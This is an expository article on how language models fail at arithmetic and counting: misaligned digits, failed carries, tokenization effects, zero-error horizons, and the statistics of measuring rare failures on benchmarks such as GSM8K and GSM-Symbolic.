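To count as misaligned, an answer had to match a shifted sum in at least its first six digits, which a random answer would do about 0.002% of the time. To count as a close carry, an error's first wrong digit from the left had to be 1 too high next to a column that adds up to 9, or 1 too low next to a column that adds up to 10. About a fifth of columns are borderline in this way, and only one of the nine possible wrong digits fits, so a random wrong digit would qualify about 2% of the time. Chance therefore can't explain the shares in the table.

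| Model | Errors of these two kinds | Digits per token | Most common slip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92.4% | 1 | 1 place |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 87.9% | up to 3 | 3 places |
| GPT-4o | 77.5% | up to 3 | 3 places |
| GPT-5 | 62.9% | up to 3 | varied in direction |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.4% | 1 | 1 place |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.6% | 1 | 1 place |

Most of Claude Opus 4.1's errors were failed carries, while most of GPT-5's and Gemini 2.5 Pro's were misalignments. Some models also gave runaway answers, which were at least 50% too long and sometimes had thousands of digits. Many errors remain unexplained, especially for GPT-5 and the smaller models.

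### Whether failed carries are random

Bie and colleagues also asked whether one failed carry makes another more likely. They compared the results with a simple model in which every borderline column has the same risk of error, p, regardless of what happened at the others. The chance of making no errors at n borderline columns is then (1 − p)ⁿ. In sums with exactly 15 borderline columns, typically about 75 digits long, they counted how many of these columns the language models got right before the first failed carry.

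The counts were often close to the prediction, especially for Gemma 3 27B. Several models did better than predicted at the last borderline column, so the risk isn't quite the same in every column. Even if errors are independent between columns, a model could still fail at the same column every time it receives the same sum.

The formula shows why a few sums tried by hand reveal so little. Suppose p is 2%. A 100-digit sum has about 20 borderline columns, so the model gets all of them right only 67% of the time. But people tend to try short sums because they can check them in their heads. A three-digit sum has 0.6 borderline columns on average, so ten such sums have about six in total, and someone who tries them has an 89% chance of seeing no failed carry.

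### How number tokens can misalign digits

The most common error in the table is usually one token long, which suggests that tokenization contributes to it. GPT-5's tokenizer splits a number into groups of three digits from the left, leaving one or two digits at the end unless the length is a multiple of three. GPT-5 was more accurate at lengths that were multiples of three, particularly for longer numbers. In GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1, the rate of misalignment also rose and fell in a three-digit cycle. The researchers found no such pattern in the Google models, which appear to read each digit as a separate token.

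In an older experiment, reported in *Tokenization counts*, Singh and Strouse (2024) tested the effect of this grouping directly. They gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 sums of seven- to nine-digit numbers, with and without commas. The commas force the software to group digits from the right, as people do. The table shows how the software split one of the sums, and the models' accuracy on 90 of them.

| | No commas | Commas |
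|---|---|---|
| First number | 830 · 208 · 0 | 8 · 302 · 080 |
| Second number | 352 · 945 · 6 | 3 · 529 · 456 |
| Answer | 118 · 315 · 36 | 11 · 831 · 536 |
| GPT-3.5 right | 75.6% | 97.8% |
| GPT-4 right | 84.4% | 98.9% |

With commas, each token of the answer is the sum of the two tokens above it. Without commas, the first tokens, 830 and 352, add up to 1,182, and a carry from the next pair makes it 1,183. The first token of the answer holds only 118, so the 3 becomes the first digit of the second token, followed by two digits from the next pair's sum.

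When the answer was longer than both numbers and there were no commas, GPT-3.5 got only 8.25% of the sums right. Nearly all its wrong answers had the first three digits right and the fourth wrong. When the answer was as long as one of the numbers, it made only 56 errors in 900 sums, even though two thirds of those sums paired numbers of different lengths, whose tokens don't line up with each other. The errors seem to have come more from how the answer was split into tokens than from lining up the two numbers, so this isn't quite the same failure as the slips that Bie and colleagues found.

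Singh and Strouse ruled out some other explanations. Dollar signs and hash signs worked about as well as commas, so the benefit didn't depend on the model having seen numbers written that way. Adding spaces to give the model more tokens to process didn't help. When GPT-3.5 first copied out the addition problem with commas and then solved it, it did nearly as well as when the question already had commas.

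GPT-3 had a token for some three-digit numbers but not for others, with no clear pattern. Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) report in *Close enough?* that Qwen and Gemma models give each digit its own token, while Llama 3 gives whole numbers of up to three digits one token each. Single-digit tokens avoid the spillover in the table, but they don't prevent slips. In Bie and colleagues' test, the models that use them tended to misalign numbers more often overall. Those models differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of tokens. Singh and Strouse say that training the same model on the same text with different number tokens could isolate it, but would cost more than academic researchers can afford.

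### Why the kind of error matters

Suppose two models each get 80% of 60-digit sums right, but all of one model's errors are misalignments and all of the other's are failed carries. Their developers have different problems to solve. Changing how the software groups digits might help the first model. The second probably needs more training on borderline columns, or instructions to write out every carry.

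The errors also differ in how easily users would notice them. In the worked example, 5,051,794 is more than six times too large, and anyone with a rough idea of the total would notice. The answer 797,052 is only about 0.1% too low, so it looks reasonable.

Knowing the kinds of error also helps a developer write better tests. Sums with many column totals of 9 or 10 will reveal failed carries much faster than random sums of the same length. A tester who tries only numbers of 30, 60 and 90 digits will see GPT-5's best results, since all three lengths are multiples of three.

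### What happens inside a model during a short sum

An answer that fits one of these patterns doesn't prove that the model adds column by column. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a different method in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model added 36 and 59, one set of internal calculations estimated the rough size of the answer while another worked out its last digit, and the two combined to give 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method of carrying the 1, which it had presumably learned from people's written explanations. Anthropic cautions that its technique captures only a fraction of a model's computation, even on short prompts.

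Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, found something similar in Llama 3 8B and three other models. They traced the calculation to individual neurons, the small units in a network's layers. Only about 1.5% of the neurons in each of the later layers mattered much, and most of these acted like simple rules of thumb. For 226 − 68, for example, one neuron responds because the answer lies between 150 and 180, and slightly raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Other neurons respond to other features of the problem, and the right answer usually gets the highest score. When the researchers switched off all the neurons that followed one type of rule, accuracy on the problems that rule applied to fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%.

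They then compared 50 sums that Llama got right with 50 that it got wrong. On average, slightly more rules were relevant to the wrong sums, but together these rules added a little less to the right answer's score. So Llama may get a sum wrong because the rules' combined contribution is too small, rather than because a single step is faulty.

If a model adds long numbers by repeating this kind of calculation for each token of the answer, it has many chances to make a mistake, which would explain why accuracy falls with length. But both studies used short numbers. Nikankin and colleagues used only numbers that fit in one token, and they warn that models with single-digit tokens may work differently. Neither study explains misaligned digits, because adding numbers as short as 36 and 59 doesn't require a model to match up long rows of digits.

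### Where a carry goes wrong

Longer numbers are also harder because a model writes its answer from left to right, so it needs to know about a carry before it reaches the column that produces it. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025) argue in *The Lookahead Limitation* that models handle this by looking only one column ahead. In 147 + 255, the tens add up to 9, so whether they produce a carry depends on the units, which are two columns away from the first digit of the answer.

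Researchers tested Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B, two small models that tokenize numbers one digit at a time, on five sets of 100 sums, each with a different pattern of carries. The models had trouble with the first digit of the answer mainly in the two sets where the tens digits added up to 9. While the models were producing the first digit, probes recovered the units digit of the answer less than 24% of the time, so the models had apparently not worked out the units digit yet.

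Baeumel and colleagues also calculate that a model looking ahead one column should get the first digit right 97.4% of the time, close to what they measured, but they assume that all 19 possible totals of two digits are equally likely. With random digits, a total of 9 comes up in 10% of cases, and guessing in those cases would give 95% accuracy overall. Gemma scored 97% to 98%, so it probably uses some information from beyond the next column. The separate sets of sums are better evidence for the theory.

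One-column lookahead can explain only one of the failed carries in the worked example, the one in 898,052, where 7 + 2 = 9 leaves the carry in doubt. It doesn't explain 797,052, because 6 + 4 = 10 produces a carry whatever comes after it.

Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, offer an account that covers both. They propose that a model represents the carry as a continuous quantity, Φ, before turning it into a whole number. For the carry into the thousands column, the digits to the right are 638 and 414, which add up to 1,052, so Φ is 1.052. For the carry into the hundred-thousands, 72,638 + 25,414 = 98,052, so Φ is 0.98052. The correct carry is Φ rounded down, but the model's version of Φ contains some random noise, ε:

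carry used = (Φ + ε), rounded down to a whole number

An error occurs when the noise pushes the quantity Φ across a whole number. The researchers had Qwen3-4B, a small model, add three 10-digit numbers at a time, and estimated that the noise had a standard deviation of about 0.05. With that much noise, the carry where Φ is 0.98052 would be wrong about 35% of the time, and the one where Φ is 1.052 about 15% of the time. The carry from the tens into the hundreds, where Φ is 0.52, would almost never be wrong.

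The model's off-by-one errors clustered near whole numbers, much as the formula predicts. The researchers could change the digit the model wrote by shifting its activations towards a higher or lower carry. When they rebuilt each digit from probes, accuracy was 96.0% with the true carry supplied and 90.5% with the true column total supplied, so the carry was the weaker part of the calculation.

This is good evidence for one small model. It also implies that a borderline column with a Φ of 0.99 is riskier than one with a Φ of 0.91, whereas Bie and colleagues' formula uses the same risk for all borderline columns. Nobody has shown that GPT-5 or its successors add this way, and the theory fitted poorly when Bolton and colleagues tried it on small multiplications.

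### Why 9.11 can come out larger than 9.9

Many models have answered that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. This failure differs from those above because the numbers are short and the task involves no addition. It only requires reading the 9 after the point as nine tenths and the 11 as eleven hundredths.

*Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, attributes the error of ranking 9.11 above 9.9 to tokenization. Tokenizers often split 9.11 into "9", "." and "11", and 9.9 into "9", "." and "9". The model then compares the last tokens, 11 and 9, and ranks 9.11 higher.

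Tokens can't be the whole explanation, because a model with single-digit tokens can make the same mistake. *Tool-Augmented Policy Optimization* (2025) shows Qwen2.5-7B comparing 9.11 with 9.8. The model correctly notes that the whole-number parts are equal, then reasons that .11 is greater than .8 because 11 is greater than 8. Qwen models split 11 into two tokens, so the model must have recombined the digits and treated them as a whole number. Writing out the steps didn't help, because one of them was wrong. A smaller reasoning model in *Concise Reasoning in the Lens of Lagrangian Optimization* (2025) compared 8.11 with 8.9 correctly by first rewriting 8.9 as 8.90. Both are single examples, though.

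In 2024, Transluce, a non-profit research lab, looked for a cause inside Llama 3.1 8B. It found that the question activated neurons associated with Bible verses and the September 11 attacks, and that switching off such neurons could correct the answer. These associations are a plausible cause, since verse 9:11 comes after verse 9:9, and September 11 after September 9. The experiment shows that the neurons affect the answer, but a neuron can have several functions, so switching them off might have worked for a reason unrelated to verses or dates. The experiment also tested only one small model, and other models may make the same mistake for different reasons.

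## Testing every small case: the zero-error horizon

Bie and colleagues had to rely on samples because there are about 10²⁰⁰ possible sums of two 100-digit numbers. When problems are small, a program can try every one. In *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five*, Sato (2026) did this with GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025, starting with the smallest problems and increasing the size until the model made a mistake. A model's zero-error horizon is the largest problem size up to which it makes no mistakes.

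To measure a horizon, the tester fixes the model, the task and the exact wording of the prompt. Let T(n) be the set of all instances of the task up to size n, and let C be the set of instances that the model answers correctly under greedy decoding. Then

horizon = the largest n for which every instance in T(n) is also in C

Parity is the easiest example to follow. A string of 0s and 1s has parity 0 if it contains an even number of 1s, and parity 1 if it contains an odd number. There are 2 strings of length 1, 4 of length 2, 8 of length 3 and 16 of length 4, so T(4), the set of all strings up to length 4, has 30. GPT-5.2 got all 30 right. At length 5, it answered 1 for 11000, which has two 1s and therefore parity 0, so the model's horizon is 4. It can't have been judging whether the number 11,000 is odd or even, because that number is even and the answer would still have been 0.

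Changing any one digit of a string reverses its parity, so a model that overlooks a single 1 gets the wrong answer. But a model with a 95% chance of being right on each string would still have a 21% chance of being right on all 30 strings shorter than 11000. The error on 11000 is therefore firmer evidence than the success on those 30.

### Where GPT-5.2 first failed

Sato used the same procedure on three other tasks. The table includes how many instances GPT-5.2 had to get right to reach each horizon.

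| Task | Measure of size | Horizon | Instances up to the horizon | Failure at the next size | Right answer | GPT-5.2's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | Length | 4 | 30 | 11000 | 0 | 1 |
| Balanced parentheses | Length | 10 | 2,046 | ((((())))))  | No | Yes |
| Multiplication | Larger number | 126 | 15,876 | 127 × 82 | 10,414 | 10,314 |
| Graph colouring | Number of points | 4 | 75 | Lines 1–2, 1–4, 1–5, 2–3 | 2 | 3 |

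Parentheses are balanced if they all pair up, each opening one with a closing one later in the string. The failed string has five opening parentheses and six closing ones, 11 characters in all. No string with an odd number of characters can be balanced, so the right answer is "No" for all 2,048 strings of that length.

A graph is a set of points with lines joining some of them. The task is to find the fewest colours needed for every line to join two points of different colours. In the graph that GPT-5.2 got wrong, two colours are enough, one for points 1 and 3 and the other for points 2, 4 and 5.

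Someone trying out the model would be unlikely to find these failures. There are 16,129 products of numbers up to 127. If 127 × 82 were the only one that GPT-5.2 got wrong, a random sample of 100 products would include it less than 1% of the time. A program can also have a high average accuracy without any skill at the task. Only 64 of the 2,046 parenthesis strings up to length 10 are balanced, so a program that always answered "No" would be 96.9% accurate. Its horizon would be only 1, because it would fail on the two-character string "()".

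Sato published commands that anyone with access to GPT-5.2 could run to check the errors. The commands include the exact prompt, which most of the "strawberry" screenshots didn't. The tester can also check a specific failure to see whether the model made a mistake or the marking program misread a correct answer. But one failure at a given size is enough to set the horizon, so the horizon doesn't show how many of the other 31 strings of length 5 the model would get wrong.

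### Equal accuracy, different horizons

Sato also tested seven sizes of Qwen2.5, a family of open-weight models from 2024, on all 9,801 products from 1 × 1 to 99 × 99. The last two columns of the table give evidence about how the models multiply.

| Parameters | Horizon | Accuracy | Wrong answers | Wrong by 10, 20, … or 100 | Correlation with frequency in web text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 0 | 55.0% | 4,412 | 58% | 0.27 |
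| 1.5 billion | 20 | 75.9% | 2,360 | 78% | 0.20 |
| 3 billion | 15 | 79.3% | 2,032 | 76% | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | 22 | 93.2% | 668 | 84% | 0.11 |
| 14 billion | 26 | 97.1% | 287 | 87% | 0.07 |
| 32 billion | 33 | 98.6% | 140 | 86% | 0.04 |
| 72 billion | 42 | 98.6% | 141 | 90% | 0.04 |

The two largest models are almost equally accurate, with 140 and 141 errors, but their horizons are 33 and 42. The horizon depends only on the size of the smallest problem a model gets wrong, not on how many it gets wrong. The 32-billion-parameter model failed at 34 × 29, giving 1,006 instead of 986. The 72-billion-parameter model made no errors until one of the numbers being multiplied was 43.

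The two measures can differ widely. The smallest model got more than half of the products right, but its horizon is 0 because it answered 2 for 1 × 1.

Sato argues that the horizon is the more objective measure because the tester doesn't choose a range. The 7-billion-parameter model looks almost as good as the 72-billion-parameter one on products up to 20 × 20 or 50 × 50, but it makes nearly five times as many errors on products up to 99 × 99. Scores on a fixed range also approach the maximum as models improve, whereas a horizon can keep growing.

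But the tester still has to choose how to measure size. All six models with at least 1.5 billion parameters got every single-digit product right and at least one two-digit product wrong. If size meant the number of digits in the larger number, all six would have a horizon of 1, including the models whose horizons are now 33 and 42.

### Remembering products or working them out

A model can get a product right by recalling it from the training text or by applying a procedure. Sato expects recall to leave gaps in unpredictable places, including among small numbers, which would keep the horizon low even as accuracy rises. The smaller Qwen models fit this description. Between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, accuracy rose from 75.9% to 93.2%, but the horizon rose only from 20 to 22. Above 7 billion parameters, the horizon grew steadily, which Sato takes as a sign that larger models increasingly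 calculate products instead of recalling them.

The larger models' errors are not scattered at random. If the 32-billion-parameter model's 140 errors were scattered at random over the 9,801 products, it would have less than a one in a million chance of getting every product up to 33 × 33 right. This pattern doesn't show that the model follows a procedure, because products of small numbers probably appear more often in training text, so a model relying on memorized products would also make most of its errors on larger numbers.

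Sato tested for memorization more directly by counting how often each product appears in C4, a large collection of web text, and measuring how strongly that count correlated with correct answers. The correlation fell from 0.27 in the smallest model to 0.04 in the largest, so larger models seem to depend less on having seen a product before.

Part of that fall is automatic, because there is little variation to explain when a model gets nearly everything right. The highest possible correlation is about 0.86 when 45% of answers are wrong, but about 0.21 when 1.4% are wrong. As a share of that maximum, the correlation still falls, from roughly 31% to 18%, but this is a much smaller drop than in the raw correlation.

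The kind of error also changed with model size. In the largest model, 90% of wrong answers were off by a multiple of 10, up to 100, compared with 58% in the smallest. A person who slips while carrying in long multiplication often makes the same kind of error, because the slip leaves the last digit correct. GPT-5.2's answer to 127 × 82 was 100 too low.

Carries also affected the accuracy of larger models more. Sato counted a product as having a carry if multiplying some digit of one number by some digit of the other gives 10 or more. For instance, 34 × 29 has a carry because 3 × 9 = 27, but 21 × 34 doesn't. A formula fitted to all seven models' results implies that a carry divides the odds of a right answer by about twice as much in the 72-billion-parameter model as in the 0.5-billion one. If a model only looked up memorized products, there would be no reason for carries to make it less accurate.

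Together, these results make it likely that larger models rely less on memory. They are weaker evidence that the models use long multiplication. If Qwen multiplies the way Claude 3.5 Haiku adds, with separate calculations for the last digit and the rough size of the answer, its errors would also tend to have the right last digit and be off by a small multiple of 10. Telling this method apart from long multiplication would require looking inside the models.

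### The same product in other words

A horizon applies to one wording of the question. Sato measured the Qwen horizons with five prompts, all of which asked for just the number.

| Parameters | "a*b=" | "Compute a x b" | "What is the product of a and b?" | "Evaluate: a * b" | "a x b = ?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 0 | 10 | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| 1.5 billion | 20 | 16 | 10 | 16 | 14 |
| 3 billion | 15 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 9 |
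| 7 billion | 22 | 22 | 22 | 21 | 22 |
| 14 billion | 26 | 41 | 41 | 31 | 43 |
| 32 billion | 33 | 46 | 33 | 33 | 33 |
| 72 billion | 42 | 40 | 40 | 45 | 43 |

The 14-billion-parameter model's horizon ranged from 26 to 43, although the arithmetic was the same each time. With "Compute a x b", the 32-billion model reached 46 and the 72-billion model reached 40, which reverses the earlier comparison. Larger models still have longer horizons on average, but testing with a single prompt can't reliably show which of two similar models has the longer horizon.

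A model that answers correctly inside the horizon may still fail when the same question is worded differently. The 3-billion-parameter model got every product up to 15 × 15 right when prompted with "a*b=", but with "Compute a x b" it failed on a product whose larger number was 13. Changing the wording changes the probabilities of the possible answers, so a wrong answer can become the most likely one if the right answer was only slightly ahead.

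For this reason, Sato recommends that safety-critical work measure the horizon with several prompts and use the lowest result. This is sensible, but the test is still exhaustive only over the numbers, since nobody can try every wording. A multiplication may also come up midway through a long conversation or in the model's own reasoning, where the preceding text differs each time.

Thinking Machines Lab found that the same prompt can give different answers even at temperature 0, so a multiplication that a model gets right one day may fail the next. Greedy decoding can also hide errors. Suppose GPT-5.2 had a 99.9% chance of getting each of the 15,876 products up to 126 × 126 right when sampling at random. It would pass under greedy decoding but get about 16 of them wrong in ordinary use.

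### One mistake sets the result

If a model has a horizon of 100, a slightly altered version that makes a single mistake at size 10 has a horizon of only 9. Sato considers this sensitivity an advantage in a safety alarm, and it may be, but it is a serious weakness when comparing models.

Luck can make a large difference to a model's horizon. Suppose a model gets one product in a thousand wrong, at random. There are n² products of numbers up to n, so its chance of getting them all right is 0.999 raised to the power n². That is 75% for n = 17, 51% for n = 26 and 25% for n = 37. Two models with the same error rate could therefore easily have horizons of 17 and 37. Real errors are less random than this, but the example is a reason not to read much into the difference between 15 and 20 in the Qwen table.

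Dai and Fan also tested every case when they measured how far models can count. They used strings of identical items, and a given symbol and separator allow only one such string at each length. But they looked for the length beyond which a model is usually wrong, not for its first error.

Dai and Fan's measure is steadier, but it still varies. When they repeated the measurement near the limit five times in nine models, the standard deviation was between 0.7% and 6% of the limit. Occasionally, one full measurement differed from the others by 20% to 30%. Their measure is better for finding the problem size at which a model loses a skill, while the first error is more useful to a developer who needs to know how small a failing problem can be.

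### When there are too many cases

Exhaustive testing works only while the number of instances stays manageable. The next table shows how many questions a tester would need to ask if a better model doubled GPT-5.2's horizon on each of the four tasks.

| Task | Instances up to GPT-5.2's horizon | Instances up to twice that size |
|---|---|---|
| Parity | 30 | 510 |
| Balanced parentheses | 2,046 | 2,097,150 |
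| Multiplication | 15,876 | 63,504 |
| Graph colouring | 75 | 270,566,475 |

Testing every product remains feasible for a while as n increases, because the number of products grows only with the square of n. The number of parenthesis strings doubles with every extra character, and the number of graphs grows faster still.

Sato reduced the computation these tests need. The program gives the model the question and the right answer together, such as "28 × 43 = 1204", instead of having it generate an answer. A single pass then shows whether each token of the right answer would have been the model's first choice. If the model would have written "1,204" with a comma, the program goes back to ordinary generation so that it doesn't count the comma as an error. It also processes only once any text that many questions share, such as "1 ×".

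These changes cut the time to find the 3-billion-parameter model's horizon from 2.7 seconds to 0.23, making the search about 11 times faster, and they made it about six times faster for the 7-billion-parameter model. Because the changes also reordered some calculations, rounding altered fewer than 1% of the individual results, but the horizons stayed the same. The method requires the model's scores for every token of the text, so in practice the tester needs the model's weights, which OpenAI hasn't released for GPT-5.2.

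A tenfold speed-up extends exhaustive testing by only about three characters, because the number of cases doubles with each extra character. Sato accepts this and suggests that a real solution will need mathematical proof. Until then, testers have to estimate failure rates on larger problems from samples.

### Calculators, code and reasoning

An obvious objection to these results is that GPT-5.2 could solve all four tasks with short programs if it had a tool that runs code. Sato notes that a system that uses a calculator for every multiplication may have an unlimited horizon for that task.

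GPT-5.2 can also reason before it answers, but the multiplication prompt told it to give only the integer. According to OpenAI's developer guide, *Using GPT-5.2*, the model does no reasoning by default, and developers can change the temperature only when reasoning is off. Anyone who follows the definition and sets the temperature to 0 through OpenAI's interface is therefore testing the model without reasoning. The guide advises developers who use the model this way to ask it to think or outline its steps, which a prompt for only the integer discourages.

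The objection is strongest for multiplication. Many people would get 127 × 82 wrong if they had to answer at once without paper, so a model's error on it hardly counts as a simple failure. The objection is weaker for the parity of 11000, because most people can see the two 1s at a glance.

Sato replies that the tests are meant to measure the model itself, and that a model with tools can still go wrong. It may skip a tool call because the product is small or to save space in a long task, or it may misuse the result. In Bie and colleagues' addition test, Gemini 2.5 Pro made such errors only occasionally when it could run code, so a calculator removes most, but not all, of the problem.

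Another reply is that small problems occur inside larger ones. A model may need to multiply two numbers while solving a long mathematical problem, and an error there can make the later steps wrong. Sato therefore suggests treating any product beyond the horizon as a warning sign. This seems reasonable for a system without a calculator, as long as nobody assumes that smaller products are safe.

Sato also reports that reasoning didn't always help. In OpenAI's web interface on January 22, 2026, the reasoning version of GPT-5.2 often gave the wrong answer about the 11 parentheses, across many wordings of the question. This counters the claim that the failure exists only with reasoning off. But this part of the study is ad hoc testing, and Sato gives no failure rate. It is also unclear how many tries "often" is based on.

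Tokenization may contribute to the trouble with parentheses. The tokenizers in *Failure by Interference* (2025) have single tokens for one, two, three and four closing parentheses but split longer runs. A model might therefore receive six closing parentheses as a token for four and a token for two, and to count them it would need to have learned how many each token contains. The study tested several models, including GPT-2, on finishing a line of code with the right number of closing parentheses. All of them succeeded every time the line needed one or two, but most did badly with three or four. GPT-5.2 is far more capable and may split the string differently, so this is only a possible explanation.

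Whether reasoning helps depends partly on whether a model can write down its progress in a useful form. Dai and Fan gave 13 models a history of objects changing places and asked where the objects ended up. Reasoning let 12 of the models follow longer histories, and the median gain was a factor of 4.6, but the models' counting limits rose by a factor of only 1.07. A model can write down where each object is after every swap. It can also write down whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even after each digit of 11000, so reasoning should largely fix parity errors on short strings.

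GPT-5.2's horizons don't apply to the models that have since replaced it, and there seems to be no published rerun on OpenAI's GPT-6 models. More reasoning makes the newest models more consistent on everyday easy questions. Kelly and colleagues found that GPT-6.2 Astra's score for being right every time rose from 74.3% with low reasoning to 92.4% at the highest setting, where it still sometimes got some easy questions wrong.

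## Estimating failures that occur once in thousands of questions

When a task has too many cases to test them all, testers have to sample, and a sample can easily miss a rare failure. Suppose a model gets a share p of some large set of questions wrong, and a tester picks n of them at random. The chance of seeing no wrong answer is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If a model fails on one question in a thousand, a tester who tries 20 questions has a 98% chance of seeing no failures. The tester needs about 3,000 questions for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, and about 300,000 if the model fails on one question in 100,000.

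A model that answers all n questions on a test correctly could still have a true failure rate as high as about 3/n, at the 95% confidence level. For a test of 100 questions, that is 3%. The standard formula for the uncertainty of a measured rate p, √(p(1 − p)/n), doesn't help here because it gives zero when the model makes no errors. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don’t Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, warn that the usual error bars are too small on tests with fewer than a few hundred questions.

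Asking the same question again doesn't make up for a small sample. Suppose the model always fails on one question in a thousand and always gets the other 999 right. Someone who picks one of those 999 and asks it 3,000 times will see 3,000 right answers.

### School problems with new names and numbers

Templates can supply thousands of different questions with little effort. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned 100 problems from GSM8K, a popular benchmark of school arithmetic, into templates and generated 50 versions of each, with new names and numbers. Models may have seen the original questions in training, so a high score on GSM8K could partly reflect memory. In another set, the researchers also added a clause irrelevant to the answer. They tested 25 models, all now obsolete. The table shows the percentage of questions each of five models answered correctly.

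| Model | Original 100 problems | New versions | New versions with an irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0 | 79.1 | 22.3 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0 | 82.1 | 22.4 |
| Llama3-8b-instruct | 74.0 | 74.6 | 18.6 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 77.4 |

Most models did worse on the new versions, and new numbers lowered scores more than new names did. Scores also varied between the 50 sets of 100 questions, by more than 12 points for Gemma. The irrelevant clauses had a much larger effect. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. He has 190 kiwis, but two models subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. Mirzadeh and colleagues hypothesised that models imitate reasoning steps from their training data and can't reason logically.

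In *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (ICLR Blogposts, 2025), Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov soon questioned the statistics, pointing out that scores on sets of 100 questions vary by chance. For a model that is right 79% of the time, chance alone predicts a standard deviation of about 4 points between sets, and Gemma's was 3.

The drop in average scores is also less certain than it looks. A score of 87 out of 100 could easily be 3 points too high or too low by luck. Mirzadeh and colleagues treated the original scores as exact and found a significant drop for most models. When Ivanova and colleagues allowed for the uncertainty in both scores, only 3 of the 25 models did significantly worse on the new versions, and one did significantly better. Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that this result follows from their critics' assumptions, but prefer their own.

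The new versions may also have been harder. One original problem has 62 toys, while its template produces between 100 and 500. Ivanova and colleagues estimate that the larger numbers alone would lower Phi-3.5-mini's accuracy on that problem by 4.5 points. The model's average drop over all the problems was 5.9 points. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) confirmed in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* that the new versions tend to have larger numbers. They retested 20 of the models without treating 50 versions of one problem as 50 independent questions. Accuracy changed significantly in eight models, but in four of those the change was no longer significant after they accounted for the size of the numbers. The other models may still have been affected, because a comparison with only 100 original problems can miss a drop of a few points.

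Many of the supposedly irrelevant clauses in *GSM-Symbolic* may not have been irrelevant. The dataset with those clauses was never public, so *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) used a new set of 945 questions with clauses written by Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-5.5 classified only 117 of the clauses as truly irrelevant. One rejected clause mentioned that an item had been on sale at a different price last month, which might make a reader wonder which price to use. Across all 945 questions, accuracy dropped about as much as in 2024. On the 117 questions whose clauses were classified as irrelevant, accuracy fell by at most 2 points for GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, which could be chance.

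Both studies tested GPT-4o, so improvements in models can't fully explain the difference. Ambiguous questions probably explain much of the original drop. But 117 questions can't show that the problem has gone away, because even a perfect score on them would be compatible with a failure rate of 2.5%.

### Wrong answers in the answer key

To measure a failure rate of one in a thousand, a tester needs an answer key with far fewer mistakes than that. Older benchmarks have far too many. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, gave leading models of the time questions from 15 of these benchmarks and checked by hand every question that at least one model apparently got wrong. In a sample of 300 GSM8K problems, they removed 26 bad questions and corrected the answer to one more. One bad question begins with ten stalls of cows and later refers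 to "the twenty stalls".

After this cleaning, the average number of errors per model fell from 10.1 to 5.2. In a sample from SVAMP, another set of school problems, it fell from 18.8 to 4.3. The answer keys may still contain mistakes, because the researchers had no reason to check a question if every model agreed with the official answer.

Bad questions make models look worse than they are, so when models reach about 95% on a benchmark, people tend to blame the remaining errors on the answer key. But some of those errors are real. OpenAI's o1, set to reason at length, still got two of the 274 cleaned GSM8K problems wrong.

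Vendrow and colleagues examined the real errors and found a pattern that few testers would have thought to look for. When asked how many six-seat buses a school needs for 4,422 students, the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly calculated 4,422 ÷ 6 = 737, then rounded up to 738 as if there were a remainder. On similar problems, it made this mistake 20% of the time when the right answer was prime, and less often when the answer had many divisors.

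Templates avoid most of these mistakes because a program works out the answers, but one badly worded template spoils every question made from it.

### Rare failures in clusters

In May 2026, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, used templates to measure much lower failure rates. "Five nines" means 99.999% accuracy. Moving from 99.9% to 99.999% cuts failures a hundredfold, from 1,000 per million questions to 10. (The paper calls this an order of magnitude, but it is two.)

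The researchers wrote nine templates based on GSM8K problems, each with about 100,000 versions. They tested three small models: Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b on its low reasoning setting.

They scored the models by majority vote, taking a model's most common answer over several runs of the same question and counting a tie as a failure. Voting removes most errors that occur only occasionally and leaves the systematic ones. Suppose a model gives a particular wrong answer in 10% of runs on one question and in 70% of runs on another. With 16 runs per vote, it fails the first question in fewer than 1 in 10,000 votes and the second in about 97% of votes.

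The remaining failures were spread very unevenly. The table shows one template per model for which a single value accounted for most of them.

| Model | Problem | Value | Share of questions with it | Share of failures with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | Counting coloured balls | 2/7 of the balls are the colour asked about | 3% | 82% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Mixing sugar and water | 1 cup of water in the ratio | 7% | 86% |
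| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Harvesting fruit | 35 units of land | 11% | 81% |

In one of the ball problems, a juggler has 168 balls. Half are golf balls, and 2/7 of the golf balls are blue. gpt-oss correctly found 84 golf balls but calculated 2/7 of 84 as 12 instead of 24. Qwen had trouble with sugar and water because, when the recipe called for one cup of water, it often converted cups into teaspoons, which the question didn't ask for. Names and places made little difference to either model.

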